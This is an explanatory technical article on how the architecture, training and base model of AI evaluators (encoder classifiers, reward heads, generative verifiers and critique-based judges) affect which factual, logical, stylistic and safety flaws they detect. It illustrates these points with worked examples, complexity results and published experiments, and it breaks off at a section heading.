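# How an evaluator's architecture and pretraining shape which errors it detects

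## The four kinds of evaluator and the flaws they are asked to catch

An evaluator is a model that scores or judges another model's answers. Developers of large language models use evaluators to compare finished systems and to train new ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the training into three steps. Developers first produce a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and fit an evaluator to them. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score these with the evaluator, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy.

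The score is the policy's only training signal about its mistakes, so the policy may receive no penalty for a mistake that the evaluator misses. Evaluators differ in how they process an answer, how they produce a verdict, and in their base model, which is the pretrained or instruction-tuned model that developers build them from. Any of these differences could affect which mistakes they miss. Most current evaluators use one of four designs: encoder classifiers, decoders with a reward head, generative verifiers and critique-based judges.

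### Four kinds of flaw in one answer

Suppose a user who has had a headache since lunch asks how much paracetamol to take, and a model replies: "What a brilliant question! Paracetamol first went on sale in 1985. Your headache began after lunch, so something you ate must have caused it. Take 2 grams every four hours until it passes."

The date is a factual flaw, a statement that conflicts with the world, because pharmacies were selling paracetamol in the 1950s. The sentence about lunch contains a logical flaw, a conclusion that its premises do not support. Timing alone does not establish the cause, so the reasoning would be flawed even if lunch were the cause. The flattery at the start is a stylistic flaw, a problem with how the answer is written. Lambert separates tone (blunt or warm) from format (lists, line breaks, emojis), and an answer can be flawed in either. The dose is a safety flaw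 because following it could hurt someone. Two grams every four hours is 12 grams a day, three times the usual adult limit.

Any of these flaws can also be an omission. For example, the reply leaves out the daily maximum, and a proof can leave out the one step that needed an argument.

The kinds overlap. The dose is a factual error as well as a dangerous one, and an evaluator needs both a fact (the limit) and some arithmetic to catch it. Benchmark labels don't match these kinds well. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) describes the four categories of RewardBench, a common test of evaluators, as two for open-ended chat, one for reasoning (mathematics and code) and one for safety. The safety category concerns refusals of harmful requests. A question about a headache is not a harmful request, so an evaluator could score well in that category and still miss the overdose.

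### What the base model learned to predict

Base models come in two types, encoders and decoders. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of the two, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same layers. The models in each pair differed in two ways. In a decoder, each token (a word or piece of a word) can draw only on the tokens before it, and the model is pretrained to predict the next token. In an encoder, each token can draw on the text on both sides, and the model is pretrained to fill in masked (hidden) tokens.

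*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) presents ModernBERT, a current example of an encoder. The team trained it by masking 30 percent of the tokens in a corpus of 2 trillion, mostly English web pages, code and scientific writing. The model accepts up to 8,192 tokens at once, but only one layer in three connects every token with every other. The rest work within a sliding window of 128 tokens.

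In the headache reply, an encoder's internal representation of "2 grams" can depend on the later words "until it passes". In a decoder, that representation depends only on the text up to that point, so only later positions can combine the two phrases.

### Encoder classifiers

To turn an encoder into an evaluator, a developer has to get a label or a score out of a model made to fill in blanks. Pan tried three methods. The first pools the model's representations of the tokens into a single vector and puts a classification layer on top. The second labels every token of an answer as good or bad. The third keeps the fill-in-the-blank format, with an input that contains an instruction, both candidate answers and the closing sentence "The better option is choice", followed by a masked token. The third method clearly worked best. However, official RewardBench scoring does not allow an evaluator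 to process both answers together, so Pan's scores are not strictly comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

Encoder classifiers are common as safety filters. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one to label a whole exchange, prompt and response together, as harmful or safe in a single pass. They trained it on about 563,000 exchanges labeled by a majority vote of seven automated judges, so an exchange with a flaw that most of the judges miss is labeled safe in the training data. Much of the appeal of encoders is their small size. The one in *GLiGuard* (2026) has 0.3 billion parameters, while the decoder-based filters in the same comparison have 7 to 27 billion. Unlike the encoder in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, it makes several separate predictions, including the category of harm and the type of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety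 training), and reaches its verdict by applying fixed rules to them.

### Decoders with a reward head

A reward head is a linear layer that converts a decoder's hidden state, its internal vector, at the last token of the answer into one number. The last token is the natural choice because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so no earlier position has access to the complete answer. Ordinary training also uses only the last position. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, scored pairs of answers at their halfway point and found that standard reward heads picked the better one 48 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the base model, compared with 84 to 94 percent at the final token. So the headache reply gets a single score, which gives no usable indication of which sentence lowered it.

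Developers usually train the head on pairs. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The value of $\sigma$ is the evaluator's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer. Suppose raters preferred a careful reply to the flawed one, and the head scores the careful reply 2 and the flawed one 1. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the two scores apart almost three times as hard. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, since only the difference counts. The formula doesn't record why the raters chose as they did, whether because they objected to the dose or just disliked the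 flattery.

For mathematics and other tasks with right answers, developers can train on single answers labeled correct or incorrect instead of on pairs. An outcome evaluator judges a whole solution, while a process evaluator judges each step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained both and used the lowest step score as the process evaluator's score for the solution, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a further type, implicit reward models, which have no reward head and compute the reward from how much more likely an answer is under a trained model than under a reference model.

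### Generative verifiers

A reward head discards the decoder's ability to write. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, kept it. In their simplest version the evaluator receives the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token:

$$r(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, \text{question}).$$

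A direct-verdict verifier is a language model that gives its judgment at once. A full generative verifier first writes a step-by-step check of the solution, then answers yes or no, so the probability of "Yes" also depends on the check. Because single checks can contain errors, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 for each solution and averaged the results.

The training data are written checks, which few people already have. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, write them for grade-school mathematics. They gave it a reference solution to make errors easier to spot, and kept only the checks whose verdict matched the known correctness of the answer. The trained verifier never sees the reference. Lee and colleagues filtered in much the same way. This filter tests only the verdict, so a guess between yes and no passes half the time, and a check that reaches a correct "No" by bad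 reasoning stays in the data.

One of their examples shows what the written check can add. In the problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20 percent off for taking both. The solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16. A decoder fine-tuned as a classifier gave the solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier recomputed the step, and its average score was 0.0015. On another problem, where the solution had an algebra error, the classifier's score was 0.827 and the generative verifier's was 0.438, so the generative verifier was right by a much smaller margin. Because the researchers selected both examples as illustrations, the scores don't show how often each design fails.

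### Critique-based judges

A critique-based judge describes an answer's faults in words, with or without a score. The most familiar kind is a general chat model that a developer has instructed to judge answers but not trained for the job. Its standards come from those instructions and from what the base model learned earlier. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt with instructions to compare two answers on points such as accuracy, relevance and depth, give a brief explanation, and finish with a code for the first answer, the second or a tie. The prompt also includes a warning against favouring an answer for its length or position.

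*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes these judges by their output, which is textual feedback rather than a number. To use that feedback as a reward, someone must still extract a number from it. The distinction between these judges and generative verifiers has become less clear as developers have started to train judges. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the field moved from prompting to fine-tuning on judgments, and more recently to reinforcement learning on judging tasks with checkable results. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) puts prompted models in one family and models trained to write a judgment before their verdict in another. The text also differs in purpose, since a generative verifier writes to reach a verdict on correctness, whereas a critique is useful to a reader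 even if no verdict follows.

### Two meanings of "discriminative"

Papers often contrast "discriminative" with "generative" evaluators, but they draw the boundary in different places. For Lee and colleagues, a discriminative evaluator is a classifier that outputs a score and no text, which in practice usually means a reward head. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, use "discriminative" for xVerify, a language model fine-tuned to output its judgment directly, and reserve "generative" for models that reason in writing first. Zhang and colleagues call their one-token verifier generative, although it also outputs its judgment directly.

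The label "discriminative" can therefore mislead, and "reward head" and "direct-verdict verifier" are safer names. Evidence that Huang and colleagues' "discriminative" verifier is robust applies to direct-verdict verifiers and does not necessarily extend to reward heads. xVerify also has an advantage over most reward heads because it receives the correct answer and only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches.

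### From a wrong verdict to a training signal

An evaluator can accept a flawed answer (a false accept) or reject a sound one (a false reject). Huang and colleagues studied the hand-written rules that many projects use to check mathematical answers. Almost every answer the rules accepted was correct, but they also rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, typically because of an unexpected format. What counts as an error also depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false accept if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, but is not an error if only the result matters.

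The effect on the policy depends on how the training method uses the scores. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and the program compares each score with the group's average. The difference is the answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the policy writes four replies about the headache, and one of them contains the overdose:

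| Scores, with the overdose reply first | Mean | Advantage of that reply | Effect on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | more likely |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | less likely |

If the evaluator wrongly passes a reply containing an overdose, training reinforces the overdose only when at least one other reply in the group fails. If all four replies pass, training neither reinforces nor penalizes the overdose. If all four fail, the evaluator has caught the overdose, but the policy still learns nothing from it. The advantage also usually applies to the whole answer, so in a reply that scores 1 for its sensible dose, a wrong date gets the same +0.5 as the dose.

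Over many groups, the average scores determine the direction in which training moves the policy. Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts 20 percent of flawed answers and wrongly rejects 10 percent of sound ones. Sound answers then earn 0.9 on average and flawed ones 0.2, and this gap of 0.7 still moves the policy in the right direction, though more slowly than a perfect evaluator would. But if the same evaluator accepts 90 percent of answers whose only fault is a wrong date, those answers also earn 0.9 on average, and training does not discourage wrong dates. The overall rate of 20 percent can hide this if wrong dates are a small share of all flaws. A type of flaw that an evaluator misses systematically rather than at random is a blind spot. If answers with wrong dates passed more often than sound ones, perhaps because a precise date makes an answer look well informed, training would produce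 more of them.

Reward heads rarely give exact ties, and small differences in score can become large advantages. The original formula, as Gupta and Joshi give it, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step that a later variant drops. If four replies score 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, the first has an advantage of 0.1 before the division and about 1.4 after it. If that 0.1 came from a pleasant opening line and the head did not detect the overdose further down, the update makes both the opening line and the overdose more likely.

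## Theory: what each design can compute and what it tends to learn

An evaluator can miss a type of flaw for two reasons. Either no setting of its weights would let it detect the flaw, or such a setting exists but training led to a different one. Better training data can help only in the second case.

Standard reward heads score half-finished answers at close to chance largely because of how they are trained, though this can be mistaken for a limit of the architecture. Nikulkov added two terms to the loss, one that draws every intermediate score toward the final score and one that draws neighbouring scores together. With a base model of 32 billion parameters, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1 to 88.9 percent, while accuracy at the final token barely moved (93.5 and 93.6 percent). The architecture stayed the same, so it could already compute useful intermediate scores, but ordinary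 training did not optimise for them.

### Two-way and one-way attention

In each layer of a transformer, every position $i$ in the text computes a score $s_{i,j}$ for every position $j$, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of the vectors $v_j$ at those positions:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{i,k}}}.$$

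An encoder uses the formula unchanged. A decoder sets $s_{i,j}$ to minus infinity whenever $j$ comes after $i$, so later positions get zero weight (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

Like a reward head, an encoder classifier can compute its verdict from a single position, usually the first token, which is a special marker placed before the text, as *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) describes. Two-way attention gives that position access to the whole answer, but the network has to gather everything relevant to the verdict into one vector that a linear layer can turn into a score.

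One-way attention does have a disadvantage. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) studies a task in which the text contains a series of lookup tables followed by a query. The result of each lookup, together with part of the query, determines which entry to read in the next table. The table needed last comes first in the text. A decoder has to process the tables without access to the query, so it cannot tell which entries matter. An encoder can use the query from the start when processing every table, so it can combine the lookups in pairs and then combine those pairs.

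For a chain of $L$ lookups, Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with $L$ layers fails whenever

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ the dimension of each head, $p$ the number of bits per number and $n$ the length of the input. An encoder needs only about $\log L$ layers, and its size can grow far more slowly with $n$. The proof relies on no unproven conjecture, which is rare for models with more than one layer.

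The theorem also excludes no practical model. With two layers and an input of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06, while a decoder with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers has $Hdp = 65{,}536$. The theorem proves a gap only for inputs far longer than those in use.

In evaluation the prompt normally comes before the answer, so even in a decoder every answer token can use information from the question. A decoder is more likely to have trouble when the end of an answer changes the meaning of its beginning, as when a derivation closes with "all of this assumes that $x$ is negative". The final position can still combine the two parts, but it must use some of the model's layers to do so.

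Published comparisons of encoders and decoders can seem to conflict because they address different tasks. *ENTP* (2024) covers functions that produce an output at every position from the text so far, and concludes that each type can compute some that the other cannot. Kolaitis and Sengupta have in mind a single accept-or-reject decision on a complete text, which is closer to an evaluator's job, and they describe encoders as strictly more powerful than decoders that write no reasoning.

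### The limits of a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer text adds more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$. It contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length.

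According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, encoders whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. With constant precision, they can solve only the problems in that class that need no majority gates. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the same $\mathsf{TC}^0$ limit for decoders that answer without a chain of thought. Two-way attention therefore doesn't remove this limit, which applies equally to encoder classifiers, reward heads and direct-verdict verifiers.

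Merrill and Sabharwal list some problems that probably lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$: simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine, deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph, and solving systems of linear equalities. Most theorists expect $\mathsf{TC}^0$ to be smaller than the classes these problems belong to, but nobody has proved it.

Suppose a puzzle hides a ball under one of five cups, then lists $n$ swaps. A finite-state machine with five states can track the ball. If the answer names only the final cup, an evaluator has to work through the swaps to check it, and if the conjecture holds, no single-pass evaluator can do this correctly for every $n$. But if the answer gives the ball's position after every swap, each line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so a single pass can check all the lines in parallel and then test whether any failed. The difficulty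 of detecting a flaw therefore depends partly on how much of its working the policy writes down.

### What written reasoning adds

When a decoder writes a token and then runs again with that token in its input, it carries an intermediate result forward. Each token adds another step in sequence. Let $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that decoders can solve with $t(n)$ tokens of reasoning ("chain of thought") before the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

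$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2 + n^2\big).$$

$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. By the left-hand side, $t$ tokens of reasoning are enough to imitate $t$ steps of the machine. The amount of reasoning therefore matters a great deal:

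| Tokens of reasoning for an input of length $n$ | What decoders can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $n$ | Any finite-state machine, but nothing that takes a Turing machine much more than $n^2$ steps |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |

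The second row is a bound from Kolaitis and Sengupta, slightly tighter than Merrill and Sabharwal's. The positive results use idealized decoders whose attention spreads evenly over a chosen set of positions and whose normalization is more flexible than usual.

Other results avoid conjectures. On the lookup task, Chen and colleagues showed that a decoder with a single layer succeeds once it can write down $L$ intermediate results. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that the benefit never levels off. For any reasonable function $r(n) \ge n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

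$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}\big(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\big),$$

so some problems are solvable with $n^{1.01}$ tokens of reasoning but not with $n$. The proof technique fails when the reasoning is shorter than the input, so the theorem doesn't cover a brief comment on a long answer. Experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) point the same way as the theory. On the three of its four arithmetic problems that are inherently serial, transformers could express the correct function only with written steps.

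In theory, a judge that writes a one-line remark about a long solution before giving its verdict therefore gains little over one that answers immediately. Explaining the verdict afterwards does not improve it at all, because in a decoder the explanation cannot influence earlier tokens. Averaging 32 written checks, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes the result less dependent on chance but does not add sequential steps to any one check.

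### From worst cases to ordinary errors

None of this determines which flaws real evaluators miss. If a problem lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, every single-pass evaluator makes a mistake on some input. That input could be rare or very long, and the mistake could be a false accept or a false reject.

To track the five cups through a list of swaps, an evaluator can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take about ten rounds, and many language models have dozens of layers. The limit appears only as $n$ grows without bound, so it doesn't rule out a reliable single-pass check of a puzzle that fits on a page. But training may not find such a method, and the same caution applies to written reasoning, because suitable weights can exist without a trained verifier having them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between these results and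 trained models "a central challenge".

Detecting many flaws also requires little sequential computation. In the headache reply, an evaluator needs a stored fact to catch the wrong date and a sense of tone to catch the flattery. Even catching the overdose takes only one multiplication and a comparison with a limit. Complexity theory is most relevant to logical flaws in long solutions that skip steps. Experiments are needed to establish whether single-pass evaluators do worse as solutions get longer.

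### One base model, two ways to compute a reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied the other half of the question, what training leads an evaluator to rely on. They compared a reward head with an implicit reward model. The two can share a base model, a set of preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss, and still differ in how they compute the reward:

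$$r_{\text{head}}(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden vector at the end of the answer and $u$ is the head's weight vector. The trained model is $\pi$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the same model before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number.

Several groups had noticed that implicit reward models rank unseen answers less accurately than ordinary reward heads. Nikulkov later found the same with about 72,000 training pairs. At the final token, implicit models were 78 to 84 percent accurate, below the reward head on every base model, and the gap was wider for the largest base model than for the smallest. Halfway through the answer, where ordinary reward heads are close to chance, implicit models were still 74 to 80 percent accurate.

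One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn a harder task. Raising an answer's reward also raises the probability that the model generates it, so the model seems to need to learn to write correct answers, whereas a reward head only has to recognize them.

### Learning to verify does not require learning to generate

Razin and colleagues proved that this explanation fails. Call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it places every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. They showed that an implicit reward can meet this standard even if, for every prompt,

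$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the reference probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and dividing everything by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Every correct answer then has reward $\delta - \beta \ln Z(x)$ and every incorrect one has reward $-\beta \ln Z(x)$, a difference of $\delta$. For example, if the reference model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts and $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is 10, the new model writes one about once in 100,000 attempts. The new model is still useless for generation, but its reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

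The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find one. To test that, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find in general but easy to check. They generated random networks of ten points and trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 pairs of routes, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the reward head ranked 98.0% of the pairs correctly and the implicit model 99.3%. The implicit model produced no valid routes when asked for one for each training and test network.

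Checking a route also suits a single pass because the evaluator can look up each of the ten links in the network without knowing the results for the others. The experiment refutes the idea that verifying must come after generating, but it provides little evidence about tasks where verification itself needs a long chain of steps.

### Why implicit rewards follow particular words

Razin and colleagues then asked how one training step on a prompt $x$, with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To keep the mathematics simple, they held the hidden vectors fixed and let training change only the last layer. For a reward head, the change is

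$$\Delta r_{\text{head}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g \; h_{\bar x,\bar y} \cdot \big(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that grows when the evaluator ranks the pair wrongly. The wording of $\bar y$ has no effect except through its hidden vector. If that vector is closer in direction to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's, the reward rises, even if the answers share no words.

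An implicit reward works differently. Suppose every answer is a single word and the training data contain only one pair, with "yes" chosen and "no" rejected. The evaluator then has to rank "sure" above "never", though neither word appeared in training.

For the reward head, let the hidden vectors be (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no", (0.9, 0.1) for "sure" and (−0.9, 0.1) for "never", so that words with similar meanings have similar vectors. The head starts at zero, so $g$ is 0.5. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves $u$ to (1, 0).

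The implicit model predicts each word from the hidden vector of the prompt, which is the same for all four. What distinguishes the words is that each has its own row in the matrix that turns hidden vectors into next-token probabilities. Training raises the row for "yes" and lowers the row for "no". It doesn't touch the other two. With $\beta = 1$, a prompt vector of length 1 and four words that start out equally likely, one step gives these rewards:

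| Answer | Reward head | Implicit model: new probability (from 0.25) | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1.00 | 0.387 | 0.44 |
| no | −1.00 | 0.143 | −0.56 |
| sure | 0.90 | 0.235 | −0.06 |
| never | −0.90 | 0.235 | −0.06 |

The reward head has learned something about "sure" and "never", but the implicit model has lowered both words' scores by the same amount because the other words' combined probability has risen. Further training on the same pair never separates them. Razin and colleagues proved this in general for single-token answers, assuming fixed hidden vectors, a small enough learning rate and training pairs that both evaluators can fit. On pairs of unseen words, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 0.5 throughout training. The reward head eventually ranks correctly every pair that the widest-margin separator of the training vectors ranks correctly, so its accuracy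 on these pairs depends on how well the base model has arranged the hidden vectors.

In longer answers, the implicit reward can move in the wrong direction. Its change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the hidden vectors just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[\text{same token}] - p_1 - p_2 + q.$$

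In this formula, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of each token in the other's place, and $q$ measures how much the two next-token distributions agree. Suppose "yes" and "sure" each have probability 0.4 after the same words, and "no" and "never" each have probability 0.1. Then $\rho$ is 0.54 for "yes" matched with a chosen "yes", and −0.46 for "sure" matched with a chosen "yes". So the term that rewards a word penalizes its synonym, because the synonym would have fitted equally well.

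Razin and colleagues produced such a reversal in a controlled experiment. They trained evaluators, this time updating all the weights, to prefer agreement with a statement ("In my view, the answer is yes") to disagreement ("My judgement: no"), using four fixed wordings of each. Both types of evaluator ranked the original wordings perfectly. On new wordings, the reward heads remained perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 0.02, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The choice of wordings probably exaggerated the effect. Two of the four rejected answers began with "My", and so did both new wordings of agreement ("My response would be certainly"), so a learned penalty on "My" would push the ranking the wrong way. Such a penalty is still reliance on particular tokens, but accuracy on ordinary paraphrases is unlikely to be as low as 0.02.

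### Paraphrase, translation and new subjects

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained evaluators from six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either 2,000 pairs of chat answers or 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to paraphrase and translate the chat answers for testing. The table shows average accuracy. The last column covers direct-verdict verifiers, which are discussed in an appendix.

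| Trained on | Tested on | Reward head | Implicit model | Yes/no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Chat | The same, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 | 0.667 |
| Chat | The same, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 | 0.660 |
| Chat | The same, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 | 0.672 |
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 | 0.497 |
| Chat | RewardMATH (mathematics) | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.565 |
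| Chat | RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.786 |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 0.988 | 0.515 | 0.918 |
| RewardMATH | Chat pairs | 0.487 | 0.475 | 0.540 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 0.604 | 0.740 | 0.645 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust than reward heads to changes of wording. Reward heads did score higher on every version of the chat answers, but they were already ahead on the original wording. Paraphrasing lowered scores by about the same amount, 0.065 for reward heads and 0.067 for implicit models. Translation into French lowered them by 0.107 for reward heads and only 0.030 for implicit models, though the implicit models had less to lose because they started closer to 0.5. Razin and colleagues attribute the original gap to wording too, on the grounds that new chat answers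 express familiar kinds of content in unfamiliar words. That is plausible, but the chat results alone can't rule out other causes.

The mathematical results are stronger evidence. Both types of evaluator scored 0.97 on new pairs from their own dataset. On a different set of mathematical solutions, the reward heads scored 0.988, while the implicit models dropped to chance. The reward heads may have learned to detect correctness, or some feature of layout or style that accompanies correctness in both datasets.

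The implicit models were often better when the test subject differed from the training subject. After training on chat, they led by 0.22 on RewardBench mathematics and by 0.08 on code. After training on mathematics, they led by 0.14 on code. This advantage doesn't follow from the token-level argument, and Razin and colleagues don't explain it.

They ruled out two simpler explanations for the differences. An implicit reward depends on hidden vectors throughout the answer and subtracts a reference term, while an ordinary reward head reads only the final position and subtracts nothing. They trained a reward head on the average of all the answer's hidden vectors, and an implicit model without the reference term, and the pattern hardly changed. So at least in that comparison, the reward head's tolerance of new wording didn't come from reading only the final position.

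### Verifiers that answer yes or no

A direct-verdict verifier also takes its score from a token probability, but Razin and colleagues show in their appendices that it mostly avoids the weakness of implicit rewards. An implicit reward is built from the probabilities of the answer's own words, whereas the verifier's score is the probability of the single word "Yes" after it has processed the whole answer. Training mainly adjusts the rows for "Yes" and "No", whatever words the answer contains, so the change in the verifier's reward depends mainly on how similar the hidden vectors are, as with a reward head. The match isn't exact, because similarity to a rejected answer can occasionally raise the score.

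The experiments are consistent with this: yes/no verifiers ranked the reworded statements of agreement perfectly, and their results in the table are usually closer to those of the reward heads than to those of the implicit models. These verifiers wrote no reasoning before their verdict, so the results don't extend to full generative verifiers. Complexity theory describes what written checks make possible for full generative verifiers, but Razin and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover what training on such checks would lead them to rely on.

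### What a reward head inherits from its base model

The property that lets a reward head recognize a synonym can also hide a flaw. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

$$|r(a) - r(b)| = |u \cdot (h_a - h_b)| \le \|u\| \, \|h_a - h_b\|.$$

Two replies about a headache might be identical except that one recommends a dose of 1 gram and the other 2 grams. If the base model gives them nearly the same final vector, the head will give them nearly the same score unless its weights are very large. Developers usually train the whole network, which can make the vectors more different, but the training signal for this is weak if the dose determines the preferred reply in only a few training pairs.

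An implicit reward includes a separate term for the token "2", which might make it more sensitive to a change in that one token. This could be one reason it leads on code, where a single wrong token can break a program. But one wrong digit can also ruin a mathematics solution, and the implicit models trained on mathematics scored near chance on RewardBench mathematics, which suggests that this explanation is too simple.

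## Experiments that keep the base model and change how the verdict is given

In theory, a decoder that writes out its checks can detect flaws that no single pass can. Comparing released evaluators is a poor test of this in practice, because they also differ in base model, size and training data. *Think Twice* (2025) makes such a comparison and reports that evaluators that write a critique before scoring do not consistently beat those that only output a score.

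Better evidence comes from building several evaluators on one base model and changing how each gives its verdict. Most such experiments use best-of-N selection. A policy writes N solutions to each problem, the evaluator scores them, and the result is the share of problems for which the top-scoring solution is correct. This measure penalizes false accepts more than false rejects. If five of 16 solutions are correct, an evaluator can reject four of the five and still select the fifth, but if one flawed solution gets the top score, the problem counts as a failure.

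### The first generative verifiers

When Zhang and colleagues introduced generative verifiers in 2024, the usual evaluator for mathematics was a decoder fine-tuned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect. Their best-known result is that a generative verifier raised the share of grade-school problems solved to 93.4 percent, from the 73 percent the policy solved with no evaluator. The gain over a classifier on the same base model was much smaller. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four tests, after training only on grade-school mathematics.

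| Test | Policy alone | With classifier | With generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The lead grows from 0.5 to 3.5 points as the problems get harder. Most of it comes from the written check rather than the form of the output, because the direct-verdict version did about as well as the classifier or slightly better.

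A written check adds both computation and training data. Averaging 32 checks takes far more computation than a single pass, though on college mathematics even one check per solution was enough to beat the classifier. A classifier learns from one label per solution, while the generative verifier also learns from an account of where the solution goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the quality and number of these accounts. On two word puzzles, where a program could write flawless checks for training, the verifier performed almost as well as a perfect evaluator, even on lists of words longer than any in its training data. Training the generative verifiers to write correct solutions as well improved their verdicts further.

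### Critiques in front of a reward head

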